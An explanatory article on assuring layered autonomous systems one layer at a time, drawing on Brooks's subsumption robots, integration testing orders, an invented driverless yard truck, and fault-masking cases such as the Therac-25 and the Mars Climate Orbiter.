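# Staged bottom-up assurance for autonomous systems

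## Layered autonomous systems and what assurance means

Engineers build robots, aircraft, driverless cars and other autonomous systems in layers, from motors and brakes at the bottom to planning at the top. In staged bottom-up assurance, they gather enough evidence that the lower layers work before they add a function, widen the conditions in which the system operates, or remove a human supervisor. The main reason is that upper layers depend on lower ones. Even if a planner chooses a good place to stop, the vehicle can still hit something if the brakes respond late. Another reason is cost. *SEH 5.0 Product Realization*, a chapter of NASA's systems engineering handbook, advises detecting as many errors as possible early and at the lowest level of integration, where correcting them disrupts the project least.

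Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, define an autonomous system as one that can take decisions free from direct human control. Sifakis and Harel (2023), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, class thermostats and lifts as merely automated, because a fixed control rule is enough for their simple goals. An autonomous system has to cope with situations that nobody programmed in advance. People want such systems for this reason, but according to *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from the British defence ministry's science laboratory, Dstl, it also makes confidence in them hard to gain.

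### A typical stack

A layer is a part of the system that others build on, with its own job and an interface to the parts above and below it. A driverless ground vehicle typically has the following layers, from the bottom up:

- Hardware: motors, brakes, steering, sensors, wiring and computers.
- Operating system and drivers: the software that shares out the computer's time and memory, and the small programs through which other software reads a sensor or commands a motor.
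- Motor and brake control: fast loops that compare the measured speed or steering angle with the commanded one and correct the difference.
- Perception: software that turns sensor data into an estimate of where the vehicle is and what surrounds it.
- Planning: the choice of a path and a speed for the next few seconds.
- Mission control: the choice of destinations and tasks, and of their order.

These layers differ in speed as much as in subject matter. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) describes a common pattern of three layers, with feedback control at the bottom, trajectory planning above it and decision making at the top. The bottom layer runs fastest and has to stay simple because it must keep the machine stable from moment to moment, while the top layer can use slow, complicated reasoning. The layers interact only through defined interfaces. In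 the paper's example, the Apollo missions, guidance worked out a trajectory and passed it down to control, which applied the forces needed to follow it and passed the tracking error back up.

European vehicle law makes a similar distinction. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, distinguishes operational functions, which work over milliseconds (braking for an emerging hazard), from tactical functions, which work over seconds (overtaking, choosing a lane). It excludes strategic functions, such as the choice of destination, from the driving task. According to Sifakis and Harel, a driving system may need to repeat its whole cycle of sensing and deciding about every tenth of a second, and reaching the destination may take hundreds of thousands of cycles.

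The layers form a ladder only roughly. In the aerospace scheme, navigation estimates the craft's position and motion and feeds both guidance and control, so it sits beside them more than between them. Perception in a car has a similar role. The number of layers also varies. *Timeline-based Planning and Execution with Uncertainty* (2019) describes the classical design for planning-based robot controllers as three layers (functional, executive, and planning or scheduling), but also describes an architecture called CLARATY that merges the upper two into a single decision layer. Some developers go further and train one model to map sensor data to actions or planned motion. Such an end-to-end system has no separate perception and planning layers to test.

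Computing hardware is easy to overlook because the software running on it appears to work or fail on its own. Dstl warns that hardware errors and limited precision can make a sound algorithm give wrong outputs, and that a correct decision is useless if the computer delivers it too late to prevent a collision. Developers often train an algorithm on large machines and run it on small ones that store numbers less precisely, so tests on the large machine don't establish how the algorithm will behave in the vehicle.

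### Layers by function and layers by competence

Most of the stack above divides the work by function, with each layer handling one step in the processing from sensor to motor. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, recalls that in the mid-1980s the dominant view split a robot's control system into sensing, planning and execution. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, divided the same chain more finely into sensing, mapping, planning, task execution and motor control. He pointed out that this hinders early testing, because some instance of every piece must exist before the robot can run at all. He also noted that a later change to one piece must either leave its interfaces alone or force changes to neighbouring pieces.

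Brooks proposed dividing the system by competence, meaning what the robot can do. The lowest layer of his robots only avoided contact with objects, but it ran from sensors to motors, so it already made a working robot. The next layer added wandering. In a system layered this way, each layer together with all the layers below it forms a complete machine.

The choice affects what evidence is available at each stage. A team with functional layers can test its perception software on recorded data, its planner in simulation and its brake controller on a bench. Those tests are useful, but the team cannot observe the whole machine working until the last component is ready. A team with competence layers finishes each stage with a machine it can drive around a test track. Brooks conceded that the functional steps do not disappear, since a single competence layer still has to sense, decide and act.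 But each layer needs only the sensing and processing for its own task.

Real vehicles mix the two. An ordinary truck with a human driver is a complete machine before anyone installs a perception system, so its hardware and brakes form a competence layer however engineers structure the software they add later.

### A driverless yard truck

The example here is an invented driverless yard truck, which moves trailers between parking bays and loading docks inside a freight depot. Real driverless yard trucks exist. Borrás (2026), in *Autonomous Orange*, reports that the logistics company YMX has signed a five-year agreement to run the developer Outrider's self-driving system on its electric yard trucks, in customers' yards, starting in 2026. The invented truck is simpler than any commercial product and has four layers of competence.

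| Layer, from the bottom up | Job | What the truck can do with this layer and those below it |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | Slows the truck at the commanded rate and holds it at rest | A person drives, and the truck stops on command |
| Obstacle stopping | Watches the path ahead and commands a stop if something is in the way | A person drives, and the truck also stops by itself for obstacles |
| Route following | Steers and sets the speed along a mapped route | The truck drives a route that a person has chosen |
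| Job planning | Chooses which trailer to move next, and where to | The truck works through the day's jobs with no one aboard |

The truck has worked in a fenced yard, among forklifts and people on foot, at up to 5 metres per second (18 km/h). Its owner now asks for 8 metres per second (about 29 km/h) to move more trailers per shift.

### Assurance and its vocabulary

The decision to grant that request depends on assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system behaves acceptably in a stated use. Dstl stresses that this is not a guarantee. Some of the evidence concerns how people developed the system, such as the processes they followed and the supplier's record, and some concerns the product itself, such as test results and experience in service. The evidence should include a serious attempt to make the system fail, and in Dstl's view a team that has found no evidence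 against its system has probably not looked hard enough. For the yard truck's obstacle stopping, a hundred successful stops in front of the same large cardboard box would add little after the first few, and the time would be better spent testing whether the truck stops for dark clothing at dusk.

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that the specification is right for the use. Suppose the specification requires the truck to stop for any object taller than half a metre. If tests confirm that it does, the truck passes verification. But the forks of a forklift travel close to the ground, so the specification is wrong for this yard. Further tests against the specification won't reveal the mistake, so someone has to observe how people use the yard.

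A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the truck, the top claim would be that it is acceptably safe in this yard at up to 5 metres per second. Narrower claims about the brakes, the sensors and the routes would support it, each with its own evidence. The pattern that Hawkins and colleagues recommend has two main branches, one for operation within the conditions the designers defined and one for when the system strays outside them or a person takes over.

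Companies and regulators already tie decisions to safety cases. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reports that Kodiak AI described the safety case for its driverless long-haul trucks as 93% complete in September 2026 and expected to start commercial operations by the end of the year. A percentage is an awkward measure for an argument, since one missing premise can leave the conclusion unsupported. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation for driverless systems, built around a safety-case approach, on 24 June 2026. According to a United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July, the regulation will still fail if more than one-fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within a six-month waiting period.

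For road vehicles, the operational design domain specifies much of the "stated use" in these definitions. It covers the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is designed to operate. The definition in European law also mentions geography, time of day and the presence or absence of particular kinds of traffic. The evidence for the system's safety applies only within this domain. Deciding how much detail to include in its description is hard. Hawkins and colleagues describe an office robot whose designers list "walls" and "doors" among the things it will meet. A laser-based sensor may not detect a translucent door, so the list has to include the material as well. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, Hawkins and colleagues would list children and adults separately.

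A feature is any added capability, and there are three kinds: a new function, wider operating conditions, and less human supervision. FreightWaves' *International, PlusAI and Ryder launch autonomous trial on Texas lane* describes a software release from the developer PlusAI that included the first two. It improved the handling of construction zones, which is a new function, and added driving at night, which widens the operating conditions. Safety drivers stayed in the cab during that trial. Removing them would be a feature of the third kind, even if the software stayed the same. Where the design relies on a person to watch and intervene, Hawkins and colleagues treat that person's share of the work as part of the system's defined capability, so removing the person changes what the rest of the system has to do.

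The truck developer Aurora has made two of these changes separately, removing supervision on one route and adding another. FreightWaves' *McLane and Aurora launch autonomous hauls in Texas* reports that Aurora began driverless runs between Dallas and Houston for the food distributor McLane after a three-year supervised pilot of more than 280,000 miles. At about the same time, Aurora and Volvo opened a new 200-mile route from Dallas to Oklahoma City, where the trucks started under supervision. The pilot's perfect on-time record, which FreightWaves puts first, is evidence of reliable delivery more than of safety.

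The yard truck's owner is asking for wider operating conditions. The truck would do the same jobs on the same routes, but faster, so the request looks smaller than a request for a new function.

### Evidence from the bottom, requirements from the top

"Bottom-up" describes the order in which engineers gather evidence, but requirements are usually derived from the top down. Whether a brake is good enough depends on the vehicle's speed, its weight and how far ahead it can detect obstacles. The yard's owner requires that the truck not injure anyone. Engineers use that to derive a requirement for stopping before obstacles, then use the stopping requirement to derive one for braking, which sets the pass mark for a brake test.

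Hawkins and colleagues ask that the safety requirements at each level preserve the intent of those above and remain traceable to them. Verification then proceeds upward, from components to sub-systems to the complete system. Engineers often draw this process as a V, with requirements and design descending the left arm and tests ascending the right. In NASA's account, the team at each level checks the product against its specification, then against its users' needs, and then passes it up to be integrated into a larger product. An interface contract specifies what one layer can guarantee to the next, and on what assumptions. The driverless-taxi company Waymo applies the same two directions to its safety case. According to Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) in *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI*, reviewers assess the credibility of the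 argument from the top down and the credibility of the evidence from the bottom up.

Two things complicate the V. The first is that design work can uncover hazards the initial analysis missed, so Hawkins and colleagues expect teams to revise requirements several times. The second is learned software. In a traditional system, Dstl explains, precise low-level requirements connect a test of a small part to a claim about the whole. With artificial intelligence, the high-level requirements are often vague and it is unclear how they translate into low-level ones, so engineers may have many good pieces of evidence that do not combine to support a claim about the whole system.

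The yard truck does not have that second difficulty, at least in its brakes. The owner's request changes one number at the top of the system. The engineers must trace the effects of that change down through route following and obstacle stopping to the brakes before they can tell which of their tests, all run at 5 metres per second or less, still apply.

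## Building and testing one layer at a time

Rodney Brooks proposed dividing a robot's control system by competence and building it one level at a time. The team first builds a complete robot that can do only the lowest task, level 0, and debugs it thoroughly. "We never alter that system," Brooks wrote in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*. The team then builds level 1 on top of level 0 and repeats the process for each higher level. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture because a higher layer can take over, or subsume, the role of a lower one.

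The rule keeps earlier testing from being wasted. If adding a level changes level 0, the old test results for level 0 may no longer apply.

### Levels 0 to 2

Brooks's robot was about 43 cm across and carried a ring of twelve sonars, which measure distance by timing echoes. A separate machine did most of the computing and communicated with the robot by radio. Each layer consisted of small, simple programs called modules, which sent each other messages along "wires". The modules shared no memory and did not acknowledge messages, so messages often got lost.

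Level 0 used two tactics to avoid contact. One group of modules treated every obstacle as a source of repulsion, added up the forces, and drove the robot away when the total became significant. A separate module detected objects directly ahead and sent a halt signal. Together, these tactics allowed the robot to work with very coarsely calibrated sonars.

Level 1 made the robot wander by picking a new heading about every ten seconds and adjusting it to avoid obstacles, using the forces that level 0 had already computed. Level 2 made the robot explore by finding a distant place that looked reachable and heading there. Brooks planned to find these places with a pair of cameras, but the vision software wasn't ready, so a sonar-based program took its place.

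A higher layer could interfere with a lower one in two ways. Inhibition blocks a module's output messages for a set time. Suppression replaces a module's usual input messages with others. Level 1 used suppression to replace level 0's command to flee with its own heading before the command reached the motors. Level 2 used both. When the robot had been idle for a few seconds, level 2 inhibited the wandering so that the robot could look around from one spot, then suppressed the random headings and substituted its own. In the wiring Brooks describes, neither level interferes with the halt signal, so the upper layers could not cancel an emergency stop.

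The lower layers kept running throughout. If a higher layer took too long to produce a command, the lower layer's output stayed in effect and the robot carried on with its simpler behaviour.

With only level 0 running, the robot moved to a large empty space and stayed there until something approached. Two people could herd it through doors and between rows of disk drives. With level 1 added, it set off in a random direction after a few seconds. With level 2 added, it usually picked the most distant point in the room, detoured around people who walked in front of it, and reached its goal. Sonar errors sometimes gave it a goal on the far side of a wall. It then stopped near the wall, where the goal's attraction and the wall's repulsion roughly cancelled out, and stayed there until level 2 detected that it was idle and searched for a new goal.

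The evidence for this approach is thin by the standards of a safety argument. Brooks reports that the robot wandered around a laboratory and a machine room for a few hours without a collision. He adds that the moving obstacles had "been careful to move slowly", and that a fast enough object or a cluttered enough room might make the robot fail. This was reasonable testing for a research prototype. But if "debugged thoroughly" is to justify never changing a layer again, the testing has to cover the conditions that later layers will create. A robot that explores will encounter more situations than one that sits in an empty space.

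### Counting the suspects

In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) also argued that working this way makes debugging easier. When a team adds a second layer and the robot misbehaves, the bug can be in the old layer, the new layer, or the interaction between them. Testing the old layer thoroughly beforehand rules out the first possibility.

The advantage of testing one layer at a time grows with the number of layers. If a team builds five layers separately and connects them all at once, a fault may be in any of the 5 layers or in the interaction between any of the 10 pairs, which makes 15 places to check. For *n* layers, the number is *n* + *n*(*n* − 1)/2. If the team instead adds a fifth layer to four that it already trusts, the places to check are the new layer and its 4 interactions with the old ones, 5 in total.

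Staging reduces the number of suspects a team must consider at once, but not the total amount of checking. The five stages have 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 suspects, which again add up to 15. Having fewer suspects at a time matters most when there is more than one bug. If two of the suspects are faulty, the team that connected everything at once has 105 possible pairs to consider, while the team adding a fifth layer has 10.

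The count is optimistic. It assumes that tested layers have no defects, though some may remain undetected. It also assumes that layers interact only in pairs, but some faults involve three or more. For example, the yard truck might stop too late only when the job planner chooses a downhill route, the route follower takes it at full speed and the brakes are hot. If any combination of layers can cause a fault, connecting five layers at once gives 31 possible sources, and adding the fifth to four trusted layers still gives 16. The advantage of adding one layer at a time then falls from a factor of three to about two.

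Adding a layer can also expose a fault between two trusted layers that had already been counted as cleared. For example, braking and obstacle stopping may have worked together perfectly while a person drove. A route follower brakes more often or takes corners differently, which puts those two layers into situations that their joint tests never included.

Some possible causes of a failure are also more likely than others. *Integration Testing* (Anderson, 2011) cites an analysis of critical software failures by Lutz, who concluded that faults at the interfaces between parts contribute significantly to the total. In the five-layer example, 4 of the 5 possible causes left after staging are interactions. Prior testing is good at ruling out faults within individual layers but provides much less evidence about how the layers will behave together.

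In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, Brooks listed two problems with his own and similar methods. Nobody knew how well they would scale, and nobody had analytical tools for predicting the conflicts and unexpected interactions that could arise when developers combined behaviours. The team therefore has to discover these interactions by running the robot. This is a good reason to add one layer at a time, but the team still has little basis for claiming to have found every interaction.

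### Testing in the real world from the start

The argument about suspects depends on where the earlier tests took place. In 1991, Brooks warned against testing a robot in a simplified world first, even if the plan was to move it to the real one later. He had already refused in 1986 to build his robot an artificial environment out of simple geometric shapes.

Staging makes this mistake harder to fix. Suppose the yard truck's engineers develop obstacle stopping in an empty hangar with large, matt, upright boxes. The software may come to depend on obstacles that return a strong, steady signal. Nobody chose this dependence, so it isn't in any specification. The engineers then build route following on the assumption that obstacle stopping reports an obstacle once and reliably. Wet metal and chain-link fencing in the yard give flickering signals, so both layers fail, and the engineers have to rework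 the interface between them as well as the sensor software.

Brooks did use a simulator, but he built realistic sensor and movement errors into it. Simulated sonar beams bounced off several walls before returning, or never returned, and the robot's turns and movements were off by up to 5 per cent. He thought that anything less realistic led to incorrect control algorithms. Even so, his simulated trials of level 2 used a special module that supplied exact descriptions of the corridors. The trials show that the lower layers could steer around an obstacle while following a goal set by a higher layer, but they do not show that the robot could find a corridor for itself.

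The advice is harder to follow when the machine can kill someone. A small robot that bumps into a laboratory wall does little harm, but a yard truck needs testing on a fenced track with foam targets before it goes near people. Brooks's warning still applies on the track, where engineers can limit the consequences of a failure while keeping the surfaces, weather and clutter of the real yard.

### Four orders of integration

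A software part usually receives requests from some parts and sends requests to others, which may not exist yet when engineers test it. A test driver is a temporary program that takes the place of whatever would call the part. A stub takes the place of something the part would call, and returns made-up answers. To test the yard truck's brake controller alone, engineers need a test driver that requests various rates of deceleration. To test the job planner alone, they need a stub for route following that accepts each route and later reports that the truck has arrived.

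In bottom-up integration, engineers start with the lowest parts and replace the test drivers one by one with the real layers above. In top-down integration, they start with the controlling software and replace the stubs with the real layers below. In sandwich integration, they work from both ends and meet in the middle. In "big-bang" integration, they connect everything at once.

| Order | Temporary code | Defects that tend to appear late |
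|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | Test drivers | Mistakes in the overall design, and in timing that the top-level software determines |
| Top-down | Stubs, often many | Slow or faulty hardware, and physical behaviour that the stubs did not imitate |
| Sandwich | Some of each | Mismatches in the middle, where the two halves meet |
| All at once | Little or none | Every interaction defect, all in the same test |

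The last of these has few defenders. Packt's *Integration Testing*, a chapter from a textbook on real-time software, describes it as "pretty well discredited". In slides adapted from a textbook by Pezzè and Young, Anderson lists three objections. Testers can observe little, they can't easily diagnose what they do observe, and repairs are expensive.

The choice between the others is closer than the name "bottom-up assurance" might suggest. According to lecture slides from CISS, a Danish centre for embedded software, a team that starts at the bottom finds critical errors late, because the main design problems are at the higher levels. This is a serious objection, and it could easily apply to the yard truck. Suppose the job planner, added last, saves time by sending the truck across the yard in reverse, but the obstacle sensors face forwards. Every lower layer has passed its tests, yet the engineers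 must now either forbid the planner's best routes or go back and add sensors. An early trial of the planner with stubs would have revealed the problem in an afternoon.

Top-down testing has a different weakness because it relies on stubs, and a stub is only as good as its writer's understanding of the component it imitates. *Sub-System Integration Testing* points out that stubs can become complex because they have to reproduce behaviour, while reusable low-level components already behave stably and are easier to write test drivers for. This difference matters in physical machines, where a stub that returns "stopped" when the planner requests a stop takes one line of code, but one that reproduces a loaded truck braking on wet concrete takes a research project to develop. Bruegge notes in *System Testing* that bottom-up integration leaves the most important subsystem until last but suits systems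 with strict performance requirements, such as real-time ones, and this trade-off applies well to autonomous machines.

Brooks's method is bottom-up, but it avoids some of the usual extra work because each layer runs from sensors to motors. The real lower layers are always there, so a new layer needs no stubs. In the yard truck's first stages, the person at the wheel does the work of a software test driver. Ordinary software projects can do something similar by integrating in "threads". *Testing-and-Integration*, a set of university course notes, recommends choosing modules from every level of the hierarchy so that a small piece of useful function works from input to output. The notes add that threads are not enough on their own, since the team still has to connect the modules within each thread from the top down or the bottom up.

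A team can still design from the top down while testing from the bottom up. It can test the design early by running a rough job planner against stubs, as long as it doesn't treat the results as evidence about the truck.

### When the upper layer overrides the lower one

In Brooks's method, the mechanism that lets a new layer build on an old one also lets it disable the old one, and changing the order of testing can't fix this. Level 1 works by replacing level 0's command to flee obstacles. Even if level 0 flees perfectly when tested alone, once level 1 is added, those test results apply only when level 1 is not overriding that command.

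Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone tried the method and reported the results in *Experiments with the Subsumption Architecture* (1991), which Gat quotes at length. They mainly complained that the architecture is not modular enough. Upper layers interfere with the internal workings of lower ones, so developers can't design them independently, and the upper layers become increasingly complex. Small changes to a low-level behaviour, or to the vehicle itself, required redesigning the whole controller. They also found that ranking one behaviour above another was sometimes artificial, and that the lower level sometimes ought to override the higher one.

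This is a problem for the rule against ever altering a layer. The rule is attractive because it lets a lower layer serve as a fixed foundation. But if the layers above connect to its internal wires, a forced change at the bottom spreads to all of them. Changes at the bottom are hard to avoid because tyres wear, suppliers discontinue sensors, and owners ask for more speed.

The problem appears in a small way in Brooks's own robot. The level 0 module that turns the robot has an extra "busy" output, which the paper shows in use only at level 2. Brooks either anticipated what level 2 would need when he designed level 0, or added the signal later. Adding an output is a nearly harmless change, but even in a robot with three levels, the bottom layer had to suit the top one.

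The rule against changing old layers also forces the team to fix every interaction fault by changing the new layer, even when the old layer's behaviour is the real cause. After several layers, the top of the system may consist largely of workarounds.

Brooks and his colleagues tried to improve the interfaces. Brooks reports in *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures* that his student Jonathan Connell built a version with no internal communication between behaviours. One behaviour could influence another only by changing something in the world that the other could sense. Hartley and Pipitone found this useful in only a few cases, because very similar states of the world can mean different things in different contexts. For the yard truck, a trailer one metre away is an obstacle when the truck is crossing the yard and a destination when it is about to couple. No sensor reading distinguishes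 the two, so the upper layer has to send the lower one a signal indicating which case applies.

Brooks's *Integrated Systems Based on Behaviors* describes another attempt, on Attila, a six-legged robot with 150 sensors. A few robot-wide signals, modelled on animal hormones, made some behaviours more likely to activate and others less likely. For example, a falling battery voltage triggered a behaviour that shut down the motors. This was easier to extend than a web of individual overrides, but Brooks expected that the number of signals would have to stay fairly small to keep their interactions manageable. At that point he and his colleagues had written only Attila's behaviours for walking and basic survival.

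### Advice instead of override

According to Gat's history, subsumption robots were quickly and visibly better at moving around without collisions than the planning-based robots of the time. The most ambitious of them, Herbert, was built to find and fetch soda cans in an office, but Gat found no record that it ever completed the whole task flawlessly.

Gat contrasts Herbert with two robots from around 1990, Tooth and Rocky III. Tooth had two tiny processors with about 2,000 bytes of memory each. It searched for foam cups, picked them up and took them to a light bulb. Rocky III did something similar outdoors. Both ran many dozens of trials without failing. Like Herbert, they had layers, but their higher layers gave input or advice to the lower ones instead of replacing the lower layers' results.

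Herbert's task was much harder, as Gat says, and Gat had proposed one of the designs that competed with subsumption, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment. Still, the difference in interface matters for assurance regardless of the trial counts. If route following can only request a speed, and obstacle stopping passes on either that speed or a lower one, engineers can test obstacle stopping against every possible request before route following exists. They can't establish whether the truck will stop by testing obstacle stopping alone if route following can write directly to the brakes.

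The three-layer architecture that Gat describes developed from this kind of design. A sequencer sits between the controller, which runs the feedback loops, and the slow planning software. It selects which of the controller's behaviours should be active and sets their parameters. Gat says the controller's algorithms should "fail cognizantly", meaning they should detect when they have failed so that the layers above can respond. This also helps with debugging, because a layer that reports its own failures narrows down where a fault could be.

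Gat's example is Alfred, a small wheeled robot that entered a 1993 contest. A short safety routine in its controller ran constantly, whichever behaviour the sequencer had selected. The routine immediately stopped the robot for near obstacles or slowed it for more distant ones, and let it speed up again only after a run of clear readings. One person wrote all the contest-specific code in three days, and Alfred was the only robot to finish the maze event.

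Alfred's layers weren't cleanly separated either. Gat would have preferred to put the collision response in the sequencer. But the robot detected collisions from its motor current, and by then the drive mechanism was already under strain. Stopping would have maintained the strain, so the robot had to back up at once, and the response went into the controller. The choice of layer depended on a property of the motors, which would have been hard to discover from a diagram.

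Brooks's approach still has some advantages despite these criticisms. Because his team had a working robot from the first stage, they had to deal with moving obstacles at the lowest level. He noted that traditional projects put that problem off until after they had ended. Gat also records that Connell's three-layer design, one of three invented independently, used subsumption for its middle layer.

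Animals also seem to offer some support. In *Layered control architectures in natural and artificial systems*, Prescott and Redgrave (1996) compare subsumption with rats' defences, which range from simple withdrawal reflexes to learned fears, and find that damage to the higher parts of the brain leaves the lower responses intact. In one experiment they describe, animals learned to fear a tone that came with an electric shock, then lost the fear over several weeks without shocks. After damage to the frontal cortex, the fear returned at full strength on the first trial. The higher layer had apparently been suppressing the old response without altering it.

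The same experiment shows a limit to falling back on a lower layer, because the lower layer's response no longer suited the situation when it returned. If the yard truck's route follower fails with no one aboard, the lower layers can stop the truck for an obstacle but can't steer it. Those layers were sufficient only while a person drove, so the engineers have to add an explicit command to stop when steering is lost.

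Upper layers sometimes have to overrule lower ones. Prescott and Redgrave give the example of a patient who has to suppress a defensive reflex while the dentist drills. The yard truck has to touch a trailer to couple to it, which obstacle stopping would otherwise prevent, so the engineers can't forbid all overriding. They can make the exception narrow, for instance by letting the truck approach a trailer only at walking pace, inside a marked bay and in the direction of the coupling. They can then test obstacle stopping again with the exception in place.

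## How defects stay hidden across layers

A team that adds one layer at a time assumes the tested layers work and looks for new faults in the newest one. This is justified only if the earlier tests would have exposed the faults in those layers. Many faults survive long testing, and even years of service, because their triggers are rare or another part of the system hides their effects, which is called masking. A fault that is present but has not yet caused a visible failure is called a latent defect.

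A new feature can expose a latent defect in code that nobody has changed. The failures begin with the new release, so engineers suspect it.

### The interlocks that hid a software fault

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a well-documented case of masking in a family of machines that treat cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. In the early 1970s, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) and the French company CGR added computers to two older machines, producing the Therac-6 and the Therac-20. The computers only made the older machines more convenient to use. The machines could work without them and kept their own hardware interlocks, which physically prevent the beam from turning on when something is out of place.

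AECL then designed the Therac-25 with the computer in control from the start. Its engineers adapted software from the Therac-6, borrowed routines from the Therac-20, and decided not to duplicate all the hardware interlocks, since software could monitor the machine instead. In 1983 the company analysed the machine's safety. The analysts assumed testing had already reduced programming errors and left out any that remained. They put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ without justifying the figure.

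The software mishandled corrections to what the operator typed. Two concurrent tasks used the operator's entries. One set the beam's operating parameters, and the other moved a turntable that put the right equipment in the beam's path. When the operator reached the end of the form, the first task read the entry and spent about eight seconds setting magnets. If the operator changed the mode from X-ray to electron during those seconds, the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The software apparently did not check that the two matched.

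The defect appeared only when an operator typed quickly. A cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident. On 21 March 1986 an experienced operator mistakenly typed "x" for X-ray, changed it to "e", pressed the return key through the remaining fields and turned on the beam. The patient should have received 180 rads, a measure of radiation dose. Later simulations suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000, and he died five months later. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the error message, and the centre put it back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received a fatal overdose. The centre's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her until they could produce the error at will by editing quickly.

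Users of the older Therac-20 heard about the accidents. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that fuses and breakers on his Therac-20 tripped up to three times a week whenever a new class of students began using it, then stopped tripping for months. New students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger found that certain sequences of edits blew the fuses, and he traced the problem to the same bug. On the Therac-20, independent circuits kept the beam off, so the bug was only a nuisance.

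The Therac-20's interlocks prevented potential overdoses by blowing a fuse, but for years nobody recognised the blown fuses as evidence about the software. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently didn't know that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines. The Therac-20's record could justify confidence only in the software and interlocks together, but AECL reused the software in the Therac-25 without the interlocks.

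Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the Therac-25 accidents on one bug. In their view, the basic mistakes were poor software engineering and building a machine that relied on software for safety. AECL recalled the machine in 1987 and added hardware safeguards. Thirty years later, Leveson writes in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that survive in other systems. These backups may therefore be less independent than they look.

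The yard truck's obstacle stopping can mask faults in route following in the same way. If the route follower cuts a corner towards a parked trailer, obstacle stopping halts the truck before it hits the trailer, so the fault doesn't show up in a count of collisions. An engineer might find it by counting how often obstacle stopping halts the truck and investigating each case.

### From fault to visible failure

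Voas and Miller, in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, describe three things that have to happen, in order, before a fault makes a program produce a wrong output:

- Execution: the program runs the faulty code.
- Infection: the faulty code leaves a wrong value in the program's data.
- Propagation: the wrong value affects the output.

A fault can stay hidden at any of these steps. Suppose a line of code tests whether one number is greater than another, when it should test for greater than or equal. The program may run that line many times without infection, because the result is wrong only when the two numbers are equal. Even then, later code may overwrite the wrong value before it affects anything.

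The probability of a visible failure in one run is the product of the probabilities of execution, infection and propagation, each conditional on the previous step. *PIE* (Voas, 1992) proposes estimating each of them by experiment. To estimate execution, engineers record how often typical inputs reach a particular line. To estimate infection, they make small deliberate changes to the line and count how often the data come out different. If 345 of 1,000 executions of a changed line give different data, the estimate is 0.345. To estimate propagation, they pause the program, replace a value with a random one, let the program continue, and check whether the output changes. The estimates are accurate only to the extent that these artificial faults resemble real ones.

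In an invented example, the yard truck's obstacle-stopping software has a faulty line in its distance calculation. The line runs only when the sensor receives two echoes from the same direction, which happens on one trip in a hundred. On one in ten of those trips, it produces a wrong distance. A filter then discards readings that disagree with their neighbours, so only one wrong distance in a thousand leads to a wrong stopping decision. The resulting rate is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.001, or one visible failure per million trips.

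At 8 metres per second the truck needs to start braking sooner. The filter takes too long, so the engineers add a fast-braking feature that uses the raw distances instead. Half of the wrong distances now lead to a wrong decision.

| | With the filter | Filter bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Infection | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Propagation | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Visible failures per million trips | 1 | 500 |

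Removing the filter makes failures 500 times as frequent, although the faulty line of code is unchanged. At the yard's 200 trips a day, the average time between failures falls from nearly 14 years to ten days. Extensive testing beforehand would probably not have revealed the defect, since 10,000 trips with the filter had a 99% chance of producing no failures. If the engineers now repeat the old tests of the distance calculation, it will pass them again.

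A feature can also raise the other two probabilities. A new route might take the truck past more reflective surfaces, so the faulty line runs more often, and rain might make that line more likely to produce a wrong result when it runs.

Voas and Miller also give a reason to expect masking in layered systems. When software has far more possible inputs than outputs, a wrong intermediate value often still leads to the right output. Obstacle stopping reduces thousands of distances to a choice between stopping and continuing, so most errors in single distances don't change the output.

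Their remedy is to let modules reveal more internal data. They concede that this goes against the usual advice to hide a module's workings from other modules so that it is easier to change. The conflict is less severe if engineers record the internal data in a log that testers can read but other layers cannot use.

Tests can miss a wrong value even when it spreads. *Ripples of a Mutation* covers more than 43,000 deliberate changes to programs and 1.1 million test runs. It reports that once a change had produced wrong data, the error often spread but did not always make a test fail. Tests that checked more of the data would have caught a significant share of the changes that escaped. A wrong output therefore counts as a discovery only if it meets a fourth condition, that someone recognises it as wrong.

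### A file in the wrong units

The weak point in the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter was recognizing the defect. Lockheed Martin Astronautics built the spacecraft and ran its daily operations, while the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) navigated it. The craft controlled its orientation with spinning wheels. Sunlight pushing on its lopsided solar array made the wheels speed up, so the craft regularly fired small thrusters to slow them down, and each firing slightly changed its course. Software on the ground calculated the size of the push from each firing and wrote it to a file for the navigators.

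According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the interface document required thruster impulse figures in newton-seconds, but the software wrote them in pound-seconds. A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software, which read the figures as newton-seconds, underestimated the effect of every firing by that factor.

Each program could have passed a test written by its own team. The file-writing program's output would have matched figures calculated in pounds, and the navigation program would have worked with a stub that supplied newton-seconds. A test against the interface document would have exposed the error, but the developers had not used the document properly. The board found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end.

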